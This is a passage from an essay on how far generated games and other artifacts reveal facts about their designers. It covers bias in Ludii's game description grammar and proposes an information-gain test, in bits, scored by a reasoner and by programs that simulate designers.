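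Piette and colleagues proved that Ludii's grammar can represent any finite game without chance or hidden information. But their proof works by listing every position and move, and for most games that list would be impractically long. A generator that favours short descriptions will mostly produce games built from Ludii's concepts, such as hopping over a piece, and those concepts come from games that people play.

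A plainer game description language would reduce this bias. *Regular Games* (2025) describes one based on automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. But such a language would probably make descriptions longer and reduce the share of random descriptions that produce a sensible game.

### A test for leakage

Researchers could measure how much the human content matters by giving a capable reasoner only the artifacts and asking it about the designers. They would ask questions whose answers they already know, such as which number base the designers use, how many kinds of colour receptor the designers have and whether they live in groups. The reasoner would give a probability for each possible answer.

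Let q be the probability it gives to the correct answer after studying the artifacts, and b the probability it gave before. Its score over n questions is

(1/n) Σ log₂(q / b)

which measures the average information gained, in bits. If the probability of base ten rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the reasoner gains 1 bit. If the probability of the correct answer to another question falls from 0.2 to 0.1, it loses 1 bit. Confident wrong guesses therefore cancel out lucky ones.

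The reasoner should see the questions before it gives its baseline answers, because the questions also contain information. For example, a question about colour receptors suggests that the designers can see. A second baseline could replace chess with a randomly generated game, to check whether the gain comes from the choices people made.

A language model can't take this test directly, because it already knows a lot about humans. It would probably recognise chess even without the names, and could then answer from memory. If it starts by giving base ten a probability of 99%, the most it can gain is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits, however informative the artifact is. Telling it to ignore this knowledge wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody could be sure it had.

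A self-play network, by contrast, isn't trained on facts about humans, but it can't answer questions. The test requires a reasoner with extensive general knowledge of possible designers and no knowledge of the real ones, and no such system exists.

Researchers could get closer by writing programs that stand in for many kinds of designer, with number bases, levels of patience and tastes for balance chosen at random. Each program would produce a game, and the reasoner would have to guess the designer's traits from it. A language model could take this version of the test, because knowing about humans would help little if designers who count in tens were no more common than the rest. However, the researchers would have decided how each trait affects the rules, so the scores wouldn't show how strongly real people's traits affect the games they make.

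The invented designers would be most useful for comparing methods. Researchers could run the test with and without names, with chosen and random limits, and with different filters, and measure how far the score falls each time. A high score would prove that information had leaked, but a score near zero would be weaker evidence of safety, because a better reasoner might find what this one missed.
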